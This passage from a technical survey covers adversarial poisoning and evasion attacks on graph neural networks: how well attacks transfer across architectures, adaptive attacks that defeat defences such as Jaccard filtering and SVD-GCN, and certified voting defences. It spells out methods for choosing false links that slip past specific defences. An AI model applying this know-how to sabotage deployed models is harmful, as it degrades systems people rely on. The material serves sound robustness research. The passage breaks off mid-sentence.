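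Gosch and colleagues compared ordinary training, self-training, adversarial training, and self-training combined with adversarial training on Cora. Most of the apparent improvement from Xu and colleagues' method came from self-training. Adversarial training without self-training sometimes made a GCN less robust, and adding it to self-training helped only slightly. The combination kept GPRGNN's accuracy almost constant even under severe attacks, because the model had memorised the predicted labels.

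To prevent this, Gosch and colleagues removed the validation and test nodes from the training graph. The table shows accuracy on new nodes in Cora-ML under PR-BCD, a gradient attack aimed at the model under test. The budget is a percentage of the target nodes' links.

| Model and training | No attack | 10% budget | 25% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary | 82.5% | 57.4% | 38.0% |
| GPRGNN, ordinary | 83.5% | 61.9% | 46.6% |
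| GPRGNN, adversarial | 82.5% | 73.5% | 69.0% |

Adversarial training combined with self-training makes a suitable model more robust, even when memorising the clean graph can't help. Later studies also took care to keep memorisation from affecting their results. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization* (2024) uses a fully inductive setting, and *EvA* (2025), a study of evolutionary attacks on graphs, warns that transductive tests give a false sense of robustness.

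### Limiting what a false link can teach

The inductive results above concern evasion attacks on a model trained on a clean graph, so they don't show that adversarial training protects a model trained on a poisoned one. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, note that defences against test-time attacks have advanced considerably, while guarantees against poisoning on graphs remain largely unexplored.

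For images, one way to obtain such guarantees is to divide the training data into separate parts, train a model on each, and choose the class predicted by the most models. Suppose 30 of 50 models predict one class and 20 predict another. If each change to the data can affect only one model, the attacker needs at least five changes to produce a tie. The method works without anyone finding the poisoned data because it limits how many models each change can affect.

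Dividing a graph among separate models works poorly when the graph has few labels and links. The usual version of Cora has 140 training labels across seven topics. Dividing them among 50 models would leave each with fewer than three labels on average, so most topics would be missing from each model's training data. Dividing the graph also removes the links between its parts.

Gosch, Chen and their co-authors address this by adding predicted labels and artificial links to each part before training. Across several benchmarks, their method gave stronger guarantees than existing methods against changes to both labels and links, and kept accuracy on clean data high.

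## How different can the victim's architecture be?

In most of the retraining experiments above, the victim had the same architecture as the surrogate. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture can't count on that match. Every victim receives the same false links, but architectures differ in how much weight they give a false neighbour.

| Architecture | How it combines a node with its neighbours |
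|---|---|
| GCN | Averages the node with its neighbours, giving more weight to neighbours with few links |
| SGC | Averages in the same way over several steps, without the non-linear functions in between |
| GAT | Learns from the features how much weight to give each neighbour |
| GraphSAGE | Averages a sample of the neighbours and keeps the node's own features separate |
| APPNP | Makes a prediction from each node's own features, then spreads these predictions along the links |
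| GIN | Adds up the neighbours' features instead of averaging them |
| ChebNet | Learns separate weights for information from each distance |

APPNP returns to the node's own prediction at every step. If $H$ holds the predictions made from features alone, one step computes

$$Z^{(k+1)} = (1-\alpha)\,\hat A\,Z^{(k)} + \alpha H$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a node's own features supply at least a tenth of its final score, however many false links the attacker adds.

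### One poisoned graph, several victims

*Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack* (2023) trains different architectures on graphs altered with the same surrogate, which allows a direct comparison. Although the attack is global, it skips nodes that the surrogate probably already misclassifies and, among the rest, targets those with few links and narrow margins. It considers linking each target to nodes from the target's second most likely class or removing existing links nearby, and it uses the surrogate's gradients to choose among these changes.

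The attack concentrates its budget on vulnerable nodes, where a few changes are enough. On Cora, it picked 276 targets, and a targeted attack could change the prediction for 229 of them with one false link and for the other 47 with two. A fixed GCN kept 66.3% accuracy when the attack aimed at vulnerable nodes and 75.5% when it aimed at robust ones.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each victim lost after retraining on a graph with 5% of its links changed. The surrogate was a GCN.

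| Retrained victim | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 16.1 | 11.3 | 20.5 | 49.0 |
| SGC | 14.3 | 9.2 | 18.4 | 42.1 |
| GAT | 12.7 | 9.8 | 14.7 | 39.9 |
| APPNP | 10.2 | 9.8 | 15.3 | 38.7 |
| GraphSAGE | 11.1 | 8.2 | 13.3 | 31.0 |

The GCN lost the most on every graph, as we would expect when the surrogate is also a GCN. But a different architecture gave only partial protection. GraphSAGE lost the least on three of the four graphs, but on average it still lost about two thirds as much as the GCN.

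The Pubmed losses are so large partly because the attack could make about 2,200 changes, 5% of the graph's links, for only 692 targets. The attack treats the surrogate's weights as fixed, so these results show that its changes still work after retraining. Retraining made little difference, as the GCN's accuracy on the altered Cora graph was 66.3% with fixed weights and 65.9% after retraining.

Wu, Cui and colleagues reached a different conclusion about GraphSAGE in *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024). They retrained eight architectures on graphs altered by Metattack and described GraphSAGE and GIN as highly vulnerable. They considered APPNP and the related AirGNN the most robust. AirGNN adjusts how much of each node's own features to keep. The table shows accuracy (%) before and after the attack changed 10% of the links. Amazon Photo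 is a network of products that customers buy together.

| Retrained victim | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Amazon Photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 73.5 → 64.6 | 67.1 → 55.4 | 78.2 → 73.3 | 87.0 → 60.9 |
| SGC | 72.3 → 60.2 | 67.0 → 55.2 | 79.1 → 80.3 | 91.6 → 69.1 |
| GAT | 75.5 → 64.7 | 67.2 → 58.8 | 78.4 → 73.5 | 91.7 → 70.5 |
| APPNP | 76.2 → 66.0 | 68.5 → 58.9 | 79.3 → 76.5 | 92.1 → 80.2 |
| GraphSAGE | 66.2 → 60.3 | 64.7 → 56.2 | 77.7 → 68.9 | 65.1 → 48.8 |
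| GIN | 70.2 → 60.5 | 63.7 → 50.5 | 77.3 → 74.4 | 29.6 → 27.4 |
| ChebNet | 59.3 → 52.7 | 53.0 → 50.1 | 74.0 → 61.0 | 49.2 → 33.9 |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the damage is measured. Wu and colleagues ranked models by their accuracy after the attack, which lowers the rank of any model that was already inaccurate before it. On Cora, GraphSAGE was less accurate than the GCN after the attack, but it lost 5.9 points and the GCN lost 9.0. GraphSAGE also lost less on Citeseer and Amazon Photo. It lost more only on Pubmed, which contradicts the partial graph attack's results.

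GIN had barely learned the task on the clean Amazon Photo graph, where its accuracy was 30%, so its small drop in accuracy there doesn't indicate robustness. APPNP is the safest choice on either measure. It was among the most accurate models after the attack on every graph, and it lost less accuracy than the GCN on all but Cora.

### Which surrogate transfers best

The partial graph attack's comparison of GCN and SGC surrogates, mentioned earlier, used victims with fixed weights. The table shows each victim's accuracy (%), averaged over Cora, Citeseer, Cora-ML and Pubmed, after an attack changed 5% of the links.

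| Fixed victim | Clean | SGC surrogate | GCN surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 78.9 | 62.5 | 55.0 |
| SGC | 77.6 | 56.0 | 57.4 |
| GAT | 78.9 | 64.1 | 60.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 78.0 | 66.8 | 63.2 |
| APPNP | 80.3 | 69.2 | 63.5 |

The SGC surrogate did more damage than the GCN surrogate only when the victim was also SGC, and only on three of the four graphs. Against the other nine victims, five of which have built-in defences, the GCN surrogate did more damage in all 36 comparisons. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture would do better with the GCN surrogate in this study.

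The reason for the difference is less clear. The paper describes its GCN surrogate as having no non-linear functions, which would make it almost the same model as SGC. If the experiments used that version, something other than the non-linear step caused the difference.

Wu and colleagues used more types of surrogate and retrained the victims. They ran Metattack on each architecture with a 5% budget and trained the others on the result. To measure transfer, they compared the victim's accuracy under the borrowed attack with its accuracy under an attack made specifically for it:

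$$\text{ATR} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{transfer}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{specific}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{specific}}}$$

A lower rate means better transfer. If the specific attack leaves a victim with 70% accuracy and the borrowed one leaves it with 77%, the rate is 0.10. A negative rate means the borrowed attack did more damage.

Attacks made with GAT transferred best, and those made with most other architectures transferred weakly. GCN was an easy victim for attacks made with other architectures, while GAT and APPNP were the hardest to attack.

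The measure is better for comparing surrogates on one victim than for comparing victims. It doesn't include the victim's clean accuracy, so a victim can have a rate near zero either because the borrowed attack is strong or because the specific attack is weak. The GCN lost the most accuracy under the partial graph attack on all four graphs, which supports the first explanation for the GCN.

Depth also mattered when Wu and colleagues repeated the test with GCNs of two, three and four layers. Attacks made with a shallower GCN did more damage to a deeper one than the deeper model's own attack did, while attacks made with a deeper GCN did less damage to a shallower one than its own attack. This fits the advice of Demontis and colleagues to use a simple surrogate, but attacks made with GAT, which is more complex than a GCN, transferred better.

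### Training a surrogate to transfer

An attacker can also keep the architecture and change how the surrogate learns. *Surrogate Representation Learning with Isometric Mapping for Gray-box Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2021) observes that ordinary training pulls nodes of the same class together and loses much of the information about how they were related in the graph. Two GCNs with different starting weights can then arrange the same nodes differently, so a gradient that depends on one model's arrangement may not suit another model.

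The proposed method, SRLIM, preserves these relationships in three steps:

1. Measure the distance between two nodes along the shortest path in the graph. The length of each link depends on the features of the nodes it joins.
2. Convert these distances into similarities $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, and calculate similarities $t_{ij}$ in the same way from the surrogate's internal description of the nodes.
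3. Train the surrogate to classify the labelled nodes while keeping the two sets of similarities close.

The training loss is $\mathcal L_{\text{ce}} + \lambda \mathcal L_{\text{im}}$, where $\mathcal L_{\text{ce}}$ is the usual classification loss and each pair of nodes adds the following to $\mathcal L_{\text{im}}$:

$$s_{ij}\log\frac{s_{ij}}{t_{ij}} + (1-s_{ij})\log\frac{1-s_{ij}}{1-t_{ij}}$$

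If two nodes have a similarity of 0.8 in the graph, the penalty is zero when the surrogate also gives them 0.8. The penalty rises to 0.19 when the surrogate gives them 0.5, and to 0.83 when it gives them 0.2. Comparing every pair would be slow, so the method compares nodes in small batches and reshuffles the batches after each pass through the data.

SRLIM chooses links using the procedure from an earlier attack, EpoAtk, so the difference between their results shows the effect of the new surrogate training. The table gives the error rate (%) of victims retrained after each attack changed 5% of links. All the surrogates were GCNs.

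| Graph and retrained victim | Clean | Metattack | EpoAtk | SRLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, GCN | 32.2 | 38.5 | 39.4 | 40.1 |
| Cora, GCN | 18.9 | 26.8 | 29.6 | 30.8 |
| Cora-ML, GCN | 17.7 | 21.9 | 28.4 | 29.4 |
| Citeseer, ChebNet | 31.5 | 33.0 | 33.3 | 33.9 |
| Cora, ChebNet | 20.6 | 24.3 | 24.0 | 25.1 |
| Cora-ML, ChebNet | 18.2 | 21.2 | 19.5 | 19.6 |

Compared with EpoAtk, SRLIM caused 0.7 to 1.2 points more error in the GCN and 0.1 to 1.1 points more in ChebNet. With smaller budgets, SRLIM was slightly less effective than EpoAtk on ChebNet in one case and equally effective in another. On Cora-ML, Metattack transferred to ChebNet better than either SRLIM or EpoAtk.

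Changing the architecture had a much larger effect than the new training. SRLIM raised the GCN's error by 7.9 to 11.9 points, but ChebNet's by only 1.4 to 4.5. The extra loss made the attack a little stronger, but most of the protection from using a different architecture remained.

In *Stronger and Transferable Node Injection Attacks*, Jain and Dutta (2024) instead change the surrogate after training. Their attacker can't alter existing nodes or links but can add new nodes, such as fake accounts in a social network, and choose their features and links. The victim is a trained model with fixed weights, so this is an evasion attack.

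Before designing the new nodes, the attacker moves the surrogate's weights $\theta$ in the direction that most increases its training loss, up to a distance $\rho$:

$$\tilde\theta = \arg\max_{\lVert\theta' - \theta\rVert_2 \le \rho}\; \mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta')$$

The surrogate's trained weights may sit in a narrow minimum of the loss that another model doesn't share. Moving them out of that minimum should make the attack less specific to the surrogate.

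Jain and Dutta checked the explanation by comparing the curvature of the loss in a surrogate and a separately trained victim, both GCNs. Small and moderate shifts made the curvatures more similar. On Cora, increasing $\rho$ to 0.2 improved transfer by more than 3%. Larger shifts made the surrogate inaccurate, and transfer became worse.

The complete attack, R-NIA, also uses a margin-based loss, more varied starting directions and a different way of scaling each step. Jain and Dutta report gains of more than 14% over a standard PGD attack, but these come from all the changes together and can't be credited to the shift in weights. The result also doesn't show that injected nodes designed this way would still work after the victim retrained.

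### Better descriptions of the text

Two victims with the same architecture can also differ in how they represent each node. If the nodes are papers, one GNN can use a list of the words in each abstract, while another uses a language model's embedding of the abstract, which reflects its meaning.

Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model features make poisoning less harmful. They built 24 victims by combining each of eight kinds of these features with a GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE, and compared them with the same architectures using conventional word features. Two of the eight methods, TAPE and KEA, use GPT-3.5 to generate explanations or key terms, then encode the result with smaller models. Three take embeddings directly from large models, and three use smaller language models, which developers can more easily fine-tune for a particular dataset.

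Every victim was retrained on the altered data, with 10% of nodes labelled, and each experiment was repeated five times. Six attacks changed links and three changed text. The table shows the percentage of its clean accuracy that each retrained victim lost under Nettack, with five changes per target, and Metattack, with 20% of links changed. The "language" columns are averages over the eight kinds of features, calculated from the published results.

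| Attack and graph | GCN, words | GCN, language | GAT, words | GAT, language | GraphSAGE, words | GraphSAGE, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack, Cora | 32.0 | 26.4 | 33.4 | 22.3 | 20.2 | 14.9 |
| Nettack, Pubmed | 20.7 | 10.5 | 11.2 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Nettack, Amazon products | 11.3 | 5.7 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 13.3 | 2.5 |
| Nettack, papers from 2023 onwards | 17.7 | 13.9 | 19.4 | 22.7 | 12.1 | 4.3 |
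| Metattack, Cora | 7.9 | 5.8 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| Metattack, Pubmed | 14.0 | 12.0 | 15.5 | 12.6 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Metattack, Amazon products | 3.3 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| Metattack, papers from 2023 onwards | 11.6 | 7.3 | 9.1 | 10.5 | 8.4 | 4.8 |

Language-model features reduced the average loss in 22 of the 24 comparisons. Both exceptions were for GAT on papers from 2023 onwards. Under Nettack, six of the eight kinds of features left GAT with a larger relative loss than conventional features did.

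Higher accuracy after an attack partly reflects higher accuracy before it. On the same graph, a GCN's accuracy after Metattack was 71.3% with TAPE features and 51.0% with conventional ones. This 20-point gap was already 17 points on the clean graph.

The quality of the features mattered more than the size of the language model. Ma and colleagues measured how often a paper's nearest neighbours in the embedding space shared its topic. On Pubmed, they did so 76% of the time for both conventional features and embeddings from LLaMA-2, a model with 7 billion parameters. Under Metattack, the GCN lost 14.0% of its accuracy with conventional features and 16.9% with LLaMA-2 embeddings. With embeddings from E5-Large, which has only 300 million parameters, neighbours shared a topic 93% of the time and the GCN lost 9.0% of its accuracy. Across all nine kinds of features, the correlation between topic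 agreement and accuracy loss was about −0.9. However, Pubmed has only three topics, and the pattern may be weaker on other graphs.

Another possible explanation is that the language models had already seen the datasets, including the correct labels. Ma and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning E5-Large on training sets that contained different shares of the test data. More overlap raised accuracy after attacks but hardly changed the share of accuracy lost. The advantage remained even with no overlap.

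### When the attacker changes the text too

Changing the text did less damage than changing links. The strongest of the three text attacks, MAYA, rewrites whole sentences while trying to preserve their meaning. Models using conventional features lost at most 7.9% of their accuracy under the text attacks, compared with 15.5% under Metattack, which changes links. The choice of GNN made little difference, probably because the harm occurs before the network combines features from neighbouring nodes.

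Language-model features weren't always safer. On Pubmed, the text attack MAYA reduced a retrained GCN's accuracy by 0.8% with conventional features and by 4.7% with E5-Large features. This difference mattered more when MAYA was combined with Metattack. After Metattack alone, the GCN with E5-Large was 10.6 points more accurate than the GCN with conventional features, but only 3.7 points more accurate when MAYA had also altered the text.

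Some victims seemed to become more accurate after text poisoning, and Ma and colleagues suggest that the altered text may add useful variety to the training data. A few of these apparent gains may instead come from errors in the clean results. With one type of feature on Pubmed, all three text attacks appear to improve the GCN by about 2% and harm GAT by about 5%, as would happen if someone had swapped the two models' clean results.

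The attackers in these experiments didn't know the victims' designs and used the same altered links against every victim. An attacker who used a language model's embeddings in the surrogate might choose more harmful links, but would need much more computing power.

### Classifying whole graphs

Some models label an entire graph instead of its nodes, for example to decide whether the way a story spreads on Twitter suggests that it is false. In *Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2022) attack such models by estimating how much each node contributes to the predicted class, then changing the features or links of the most important nodes. They use four kinds of model, including a GCN, a GIN and a network that repeatedly shrinks the graph by keeping only selected nodes.

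Their transfer tests are evasion attacks on models with fixed weights. Each example is a separate graph, so altering a test graph leaves the training data unchanged. The tests therefore provide no evidence about whether a poisoned training set of graphs would harm a model with a different architecture.

### Which differences matter most

How a model combines neighbours can affect its accuracy under attack far more than its features do. The clearest case is SGA, a targeted attack that uses SGC as its surrogate, tested on papers from 2023 onwards. With five changes per target and conventional features, accuracy after retraining fell from 68.5% to 24.8% for the GCN, from 64.3% to 50.3% for GAT, and from 69.7% to 61.0% for GraphSAGE. The best language-model features raised the GCN to only 44.2%, which is still below GAT and GraphSAGE with conventional features.

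Whether changing the architecture or the features reduces the loss more depends on the attack and the graph. Under Nettack, switching from a GCN to GraphSAGE reduced the relative loss more than switching to language-model features on three of the four graphs. On the fourth, Amazon products, GraphSAGE with conventional features lost slightly more than the GCN, while the GCN with language-model features lost much less. Under Metattack, each change had the larger effect on two graphs. Making both changes gave the smallest average loss in all eight rows of the table.

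GraphSAGE's advantage probably comes partly from the weight it gives to a node's own features, which is in line with the proof by Zhu and colleagues. This weight also helps explain why GraphSAGE works well with good features, since a node's own features are useful only if they are informative. APPNP's relatively small losses are consistent with this explanation. But GraphSAGE also differs from a GCN in how it averages neighbours, and none of these experiments changes one property while keeping the other constant.

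The evidence on GAT is more contradictory. Wu and colleagues found that GAT classified 81.6% of Nettack's targets correctly on Cora with two changes per target, compared with 65.6% for the GCN. Ma and colleagues found the GCN slightly ahead with five changes and conventional features, at 58.2% to GAT's 54.0%. The two studies used different budgets and targets, so GAT's learned weights may help only while most of a node's neighbours are real.

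The dataset can matter as much as the architecture. In Wu and colleagues' tests, changing 10% of links lowered the score of the same type of GCN by 4.9 points on Pubmed and 26.1 on Amazon Photo. Homophily is one possible reason for the gap, but the graphs also differ in size, number of classes and links per node.

Wu and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of structure using artificial graphs in which 0% to 10% of each node's links led outside its community. After Metattack changed 10% of the links, a retrained GCN lost 1.4 points when no original links left the community and 12.8 points when 4% did. It gained 0.7 points at 6% and lost 11.9 at 8%. They conclude that some irregularity makes a model more robust, but the results are too erratic to establish a trend, and the experiment didn't test graphs where most neighbours belong to different classes.

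## Does a failed transfer attack show that a graph model is robust?

Developers often test a defended graph network by training it on a graph that an attacker altered to mislead an ordinary GCN. High accuracy on this test does not show that the defended network is robust, because other changes within the same budget might harm it far more.

Let $a(\hat G)$ be the victim's accuracy after training on the graph $\hat G$, and let $\Phi(G)$ be the set of graphs the attacker may produce. The victim's robustness is its accuracy on the worst of these graphs, which lies between two limits:

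$$c \;\le\; \min_{\hat G \in \Phi(G)} a(\hat G) \;\le\; a(\hat G_{\text{transfer}})$$

A transferred attack gives only an upper limit on the victim's worst-case accuracy. If the victim is 80% accurate on the transferred graph, its worst-case accuracy could be 80% or 20%. An adaptive attack, designed against the particular defence, can lower this limit. The lower limit $c$ comes from a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within the budget can push accuracy below $c$.

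### How defences treat a false link

Some defences remove links between dissimilar nodes. Jaccard-GCN does this before training. On a citation graph, it measures the similarity of two papers as the number of words they share divided by the number of words that appear in either. If the threshold is zero, it removes only links between papers with no words in common. Two abstracts of ten different words each that share one word have a similarity of 1/19, so their link stays.

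In the earlier plain-average example, four false links lowered the target's score from 1.00 to −0.14. If three of those links join papers that share no words, the filter removes them and the score is 0.50, so the attack fails. An attacker who knows about the filter can pick four off-topic papers that each share a word with the target. The filter then keeps all four links, and the score is −0.14 again.

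GNNGuard makes a similar check inside the network. Before each layer, it compares the current representations of linked nodes, drops links where the cosine similarity is below 0.1, and reweights the rest.

Other defences change the structure of the whole graph. SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps only its strongest patterns (50 in the tests below). The approximation mostly erases isolated false links because they are small irregularities. ProGNN learns a new adjacency matrix during training, starting from the given graph. It penalises large departures from that graph, links between dissimilar nodes, high rank and too many links.

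Robust aggregation changes how a model combines the values of a node's neighbours. If four neighbours have scores of 1, 1, 1 and −5, their average is −0.5 but their median is 1. Soft-Median-GDC uses a smooth version of the median, which gives less weight to neighbours far from it. RGCN represents each node with a mean and a variance, and gives less weight to uncertain values.

GRAND mainly changes the training. It deletes all the features of randomly chosen nodes and penalises the model when its predictions vary between deletions, so the model can't depend heavily on any one neighbour.

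### Transferred and adaptive attacks on seven defences

In 2022, researchers tested these seven defences with transferred and adaptive attacks on Cora-ML and Citeseer, using five random splits of each graph. For the transferred attack, they altered the graph using an ordinary GCN. For the adaptive attack, they modified existing methods to suit each defence. They measured the effect on a model with fixed weights and on one retrained on the altered graph.

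Global attacks could change up to 15% of links. Each targeted attack was aimed at a node with 1 to 25 links and could make up to twice as many changes as that node had links. The researchers tuned the settings of both the undefended GCN and the defences to make the comparison fair.

A single robustness score combines the results for different attack budgets. For global attacks, it measures how far the model's accuracy stays above that of a network that ignores links, up to the budget at which the two accuracies are equal. A score of 0 means no advantage over ignoring the links, and 1 means perfect accuracy.

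Adaptive attacks lowered the scores by 40% on average compared with transferred ones, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Under the strongest global attacks, almost half of the defences were less accurate than the undefended GCN, and most of the others were about as accurate. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage in some settings. SVD-GCN did worst, with accuracy below 24% on Cora-ML after the attack changed only 2% of links.

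*Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs* (Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) concluded from these results that researchers had made much less progress towards robust models than it first appeared.

The attack on SVD-GCN shows how much the right changes can differ between models. Some links survive the low-rank approximation almost intact, while others nearly vanish. The attacker estimates the surviving share of a link between nodes $i$ and $j$ as

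$$W_{ij} = \tfrac12\,(P_{ii} + P_{jj})$$

where $P$ is the matrix that projects onto the patterns the defence keeps. The attacker then multiplies each link's estimated harm by this share. Suppose one link would do 1.0 units of harm but has a share of 0.1, and another would do 0.5 units but has a share of 0.8. The attacker picks the second, because 0.4 units of harm survive instead of 0.1.

The patterns that SVD-GCN keeps are concentrated on a few nodes, so an attacker targeting it mostly adds links to well-connected nodes. In global attacks, the nodes involved averaged 19.9 links when the target was SVD-GCN and 2.0 when it was the ordinary GCN.

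Removing real links helped attacks on GNNGuard, because a filter can drop suspicious links but can't restore real ones that have been removed. Removals made up 13.9% of the changes in the strongest targeted attacks on GNNGuard, compared with 2.3% in those on the GCN.

Adapting an attack can take little work. A first working attack took about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN.

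### Passing altered graphs between defences

The researchers also trained every model on the graphs they had designed to attack the other models. The table shows robustness scores for global poisoning on Cora-ML. A lower score means more damage. Each column shows results for attacks designed against one model.

| Retrained victim | GCN | ProGNN | GNNGuard | SVD-GCN | The victim itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
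| GCN | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| RGCN | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| ProGNN | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| GNNGuard | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| GRAND | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.12 |

On graphs perturbed to attack the GCN, GNNGuard scores 0.26 and the GCN scores 0.12, so GNNGuard looks more than twice as robust. But when each model faces the attack designed against it, GNNGuard scores slightly lower than the GCN.

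The perturbed graphs that made SVD-GCN fail left each of the seven other models trained on the same data with a score of at least 0.48. A perturbation can severely harm one model while having little effect on others.

The choice of surrogate also matters. Graphs made for ProGNN left the other models with an average score of 0.13, compared with 0.18 for graphs made for the GCN. An attacker who expects a defended victim may therefore do better with a defended surrogate. This advantage disappeared when the victims' weights were fixed, with averages of 0.35 for graphs made for ProGNN and 0.33 for graphs made for the GCN.

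The researchers published the altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A defence isn't robust if any of them causes a large drop in its accuracy. Passing is much weaker evidence of robustness, because SVD-GCN would have passed part of the test if the graphs made to attack it had been left out.

More recent results for GNNGuard need the same caution. Ngo and colleagues found GNNGuard the most effective defence in their 2026 benchmark. With one link changed, it misclassified 5.0% of targets with fixed weights and 5.9% after retraining, averaged over seven attacks and three graphs. Its error rate was often no higher than under a naive random attack. But Nettack, one of the strongest attacks in the benchmark, chooses its links using a simplified GCN that has no filter. The low error rates show that GNNGuard stops many attacks of this kind, though a link chosen to pass its filter could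 do more harm.

### How voting produces a guarantee

An adaptive attack still gives only an upper limit on robustness, because someone may later find a stronger attack. A certificate avoids this problem by covering every attack within the budget. In 2026, Gosch and colleagues extended the voting method described earlier to certify against changes in a graph's links and labels. They assign each link to one of $k$ groups using a fixed calculation on the features of the two nodes it joins, with one model per group. They also add artificial links to each group, taken from the predictions of that group's model.

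Suppose the winning class has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$. The prediction can't change as long as the number of changes $r$ satisfies

$$r \le \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. The division by two is there because one affected model can switch its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If 500 of 800 models vote for the winner and 250 for the runner-up, the prediction is safe against at least 124 added or removed links.

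The certificate assumes the attacker can't alter the nodes' features, because altering them could change which group a link belongs to. Moving a link from one pair of nodes to another counts as two changes, because it removes a link from one group and adds one to another.

With $k$ models, even a unanimous vote is safe against at most $k/2$ changes. For 800 models, that is 400 changes, or about 5% of the links in Cora-ML. The method would therefore need more models to give any guarantee on that graph at the 10% budgets used in some of the earlier experiments.

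### How strong the guarantees are

Using more models allows a larger guarantee but leaves each model less data to learn from. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, enough for 1,000 models, and an earlier certificate guaranteed 50% accuracy on it against 392 changed labels. On Cora-ML, one GCN trained on all the labels reached 78.8% accuracy, but dividing the labels among 80 GCNs lowered accuracy to about 40% before any attack.

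Gosch and colleagues used predicted labels and artificial links to restore accuracy on clean data to around 80% when they divided the labels, 76% when they divided the links, and 67% when they divided both.

They compared their label certificate with LabelCert, an exact method for infinitely wide networks, on a two-class version of Cora-ML. The table shows certified accuracy, the share of test nodes that the model is guaranteed to classify correctly under any attack within the budget.

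| Training labels changed | Voting method | LabelCert |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.5% | 68.7% |
| 10% | 36.2% | 32.6% |

The voting method's result at 5% had a standard deviation of 17.8 percentage points, so the small difference there means little. The method's main advantage is that it also works on much larger graphs and with more classes.

False links cannot affect a network that ignores links, and such a network classified 74.0% of test nodes correctly on Cora-ML. A link certificate is useful only if it guarantees higher accuracy than that network achieves. On Citeseer, the network without links was more accurate than an ordinary GCN, at 70.4% to 67.5%.

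Guarantees against changes to both labels and links were weak on the small graphs. The data were so sparse that Gosch and colleagues could use only about 10 groups, and they got hardly any useful guarantee against even one change. The method also relies on linked nodes sharing a class. In tests on artificial graphs, it began to help once 60% of links joined nodes of the same class.

### Why a GCN attack barely affected the voting models

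Gosch and colleagues also tested how close their guarantee was to the true worst case. They altered a graph using Meta-PGD, a version of PGD that uses meta-gradients, with a single GCN as the surrogate. When they trained 800 voting models on the altered graph, accuracy barely changed.

Their two reasons are that the attacker optimised the links against one GCN instead of the group of models, and that the division into groups then scattered those links among separately trained models.

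A 5% budget on Cora-ML allows 399 changes. If these are scattered at random among 800 models, roughly 60% of the models receive none, and a set of false links that work together in one GCN will almost never end up in the same model.

The assignment to groups is a fixed calculation, so an adaptive attacker who knew it could send each false link to a different model and concentrate on nodes where the vote was already close. Gosch and colleagues warn that their attack was not adaptive and describe designing an adaptive one as an open problem. The attacker would have to account for the division into groups, the training of hundreds of models and the vote at the same time.

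The failed attack therefore doesn't show whether the guarantee is too conservative. Accuracy under a well-designed attack could lie anywhere between the certified level and the level observed under this one.

### When a poor test makes an attack look too strong

Transfer tests can also err in the other direction. Lingam and colleagues examined label poisoning, in which the attacker changes some of the training labels and leaves the graph's links and features alone. They found six problems in how earlier studies had evaluated these attacks:

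- The set of labelled nodes used for tuning was much larger than the training set, for example 500 nodes to 140 on Cora-ML. In practice, a developer would train on the larger set.
- Studies did not report how much the results varied between random splits.
- They tested only undefended models.
- They gave every class the same number of training labels, even though some classes are much more common than others.
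- They trained victims with default settings chosen for clean labels.
- They assumed that the labels used for tuning were clean. A developer with clean labels could ignore the poisoned ones, and a GCN trained on 140 clean labels reached 85.3% accuracy on Cora-ML.

Some of these choices help the attacker and others help the victim. Poisoning the tuning labels, for instance, made every attack stronger. Correcting all the problems made LAFAK, the strongest earlier attack, about 9 percentage points weaker on Cora-ML, averaged over several models. Switching to ordinary random splits had the largest effect.

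The table shows accuracy (%) on Cora-ML after three attacks, under the earlier and the corrected procedures. Lingam and colleagues designed META and SGC-BIN themselves.

| Labels changed | LAFAK, earlier | LAFAK, corrected | META, earlier | META, corrected | SGC-BIN, earlier | SGC-BIN, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.4 | 76.4 | 61.8 | 79.8 | 66.8 | 76.6 |
| 10% | 67.3 | 74.0 | 59.5 | 73.4 | 60.8 | 69.5 |
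| 15% | 58.9 | 67.5 | 58.3 | 65.8 | 53.9 | 59.8 |
| 20% | 55.9 | 63.5 | 50.3 | 61.6 | 49.1 | 55.6 |

The corrections changed the ranking of the attacks as well as the size of the effect. META did the most damage at the two smallest budgets under the earlier procedure, but SGC-BIN did more damage than META at every budget under the corrected one.

Label poisoning is still a serious threat. On a tiny subset of Cora-ML with 19 training labels, Lingam and colleagues tried every possible change to a single label. The worst change lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81.3% to 64.4% on average.

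### A simple surrogate that transferred well

SGC-BIN uses SGC as its surrogate, and trains it with a squared-error loss. The surrogate's predictions for the unlabelled nodes then have an exact formula:

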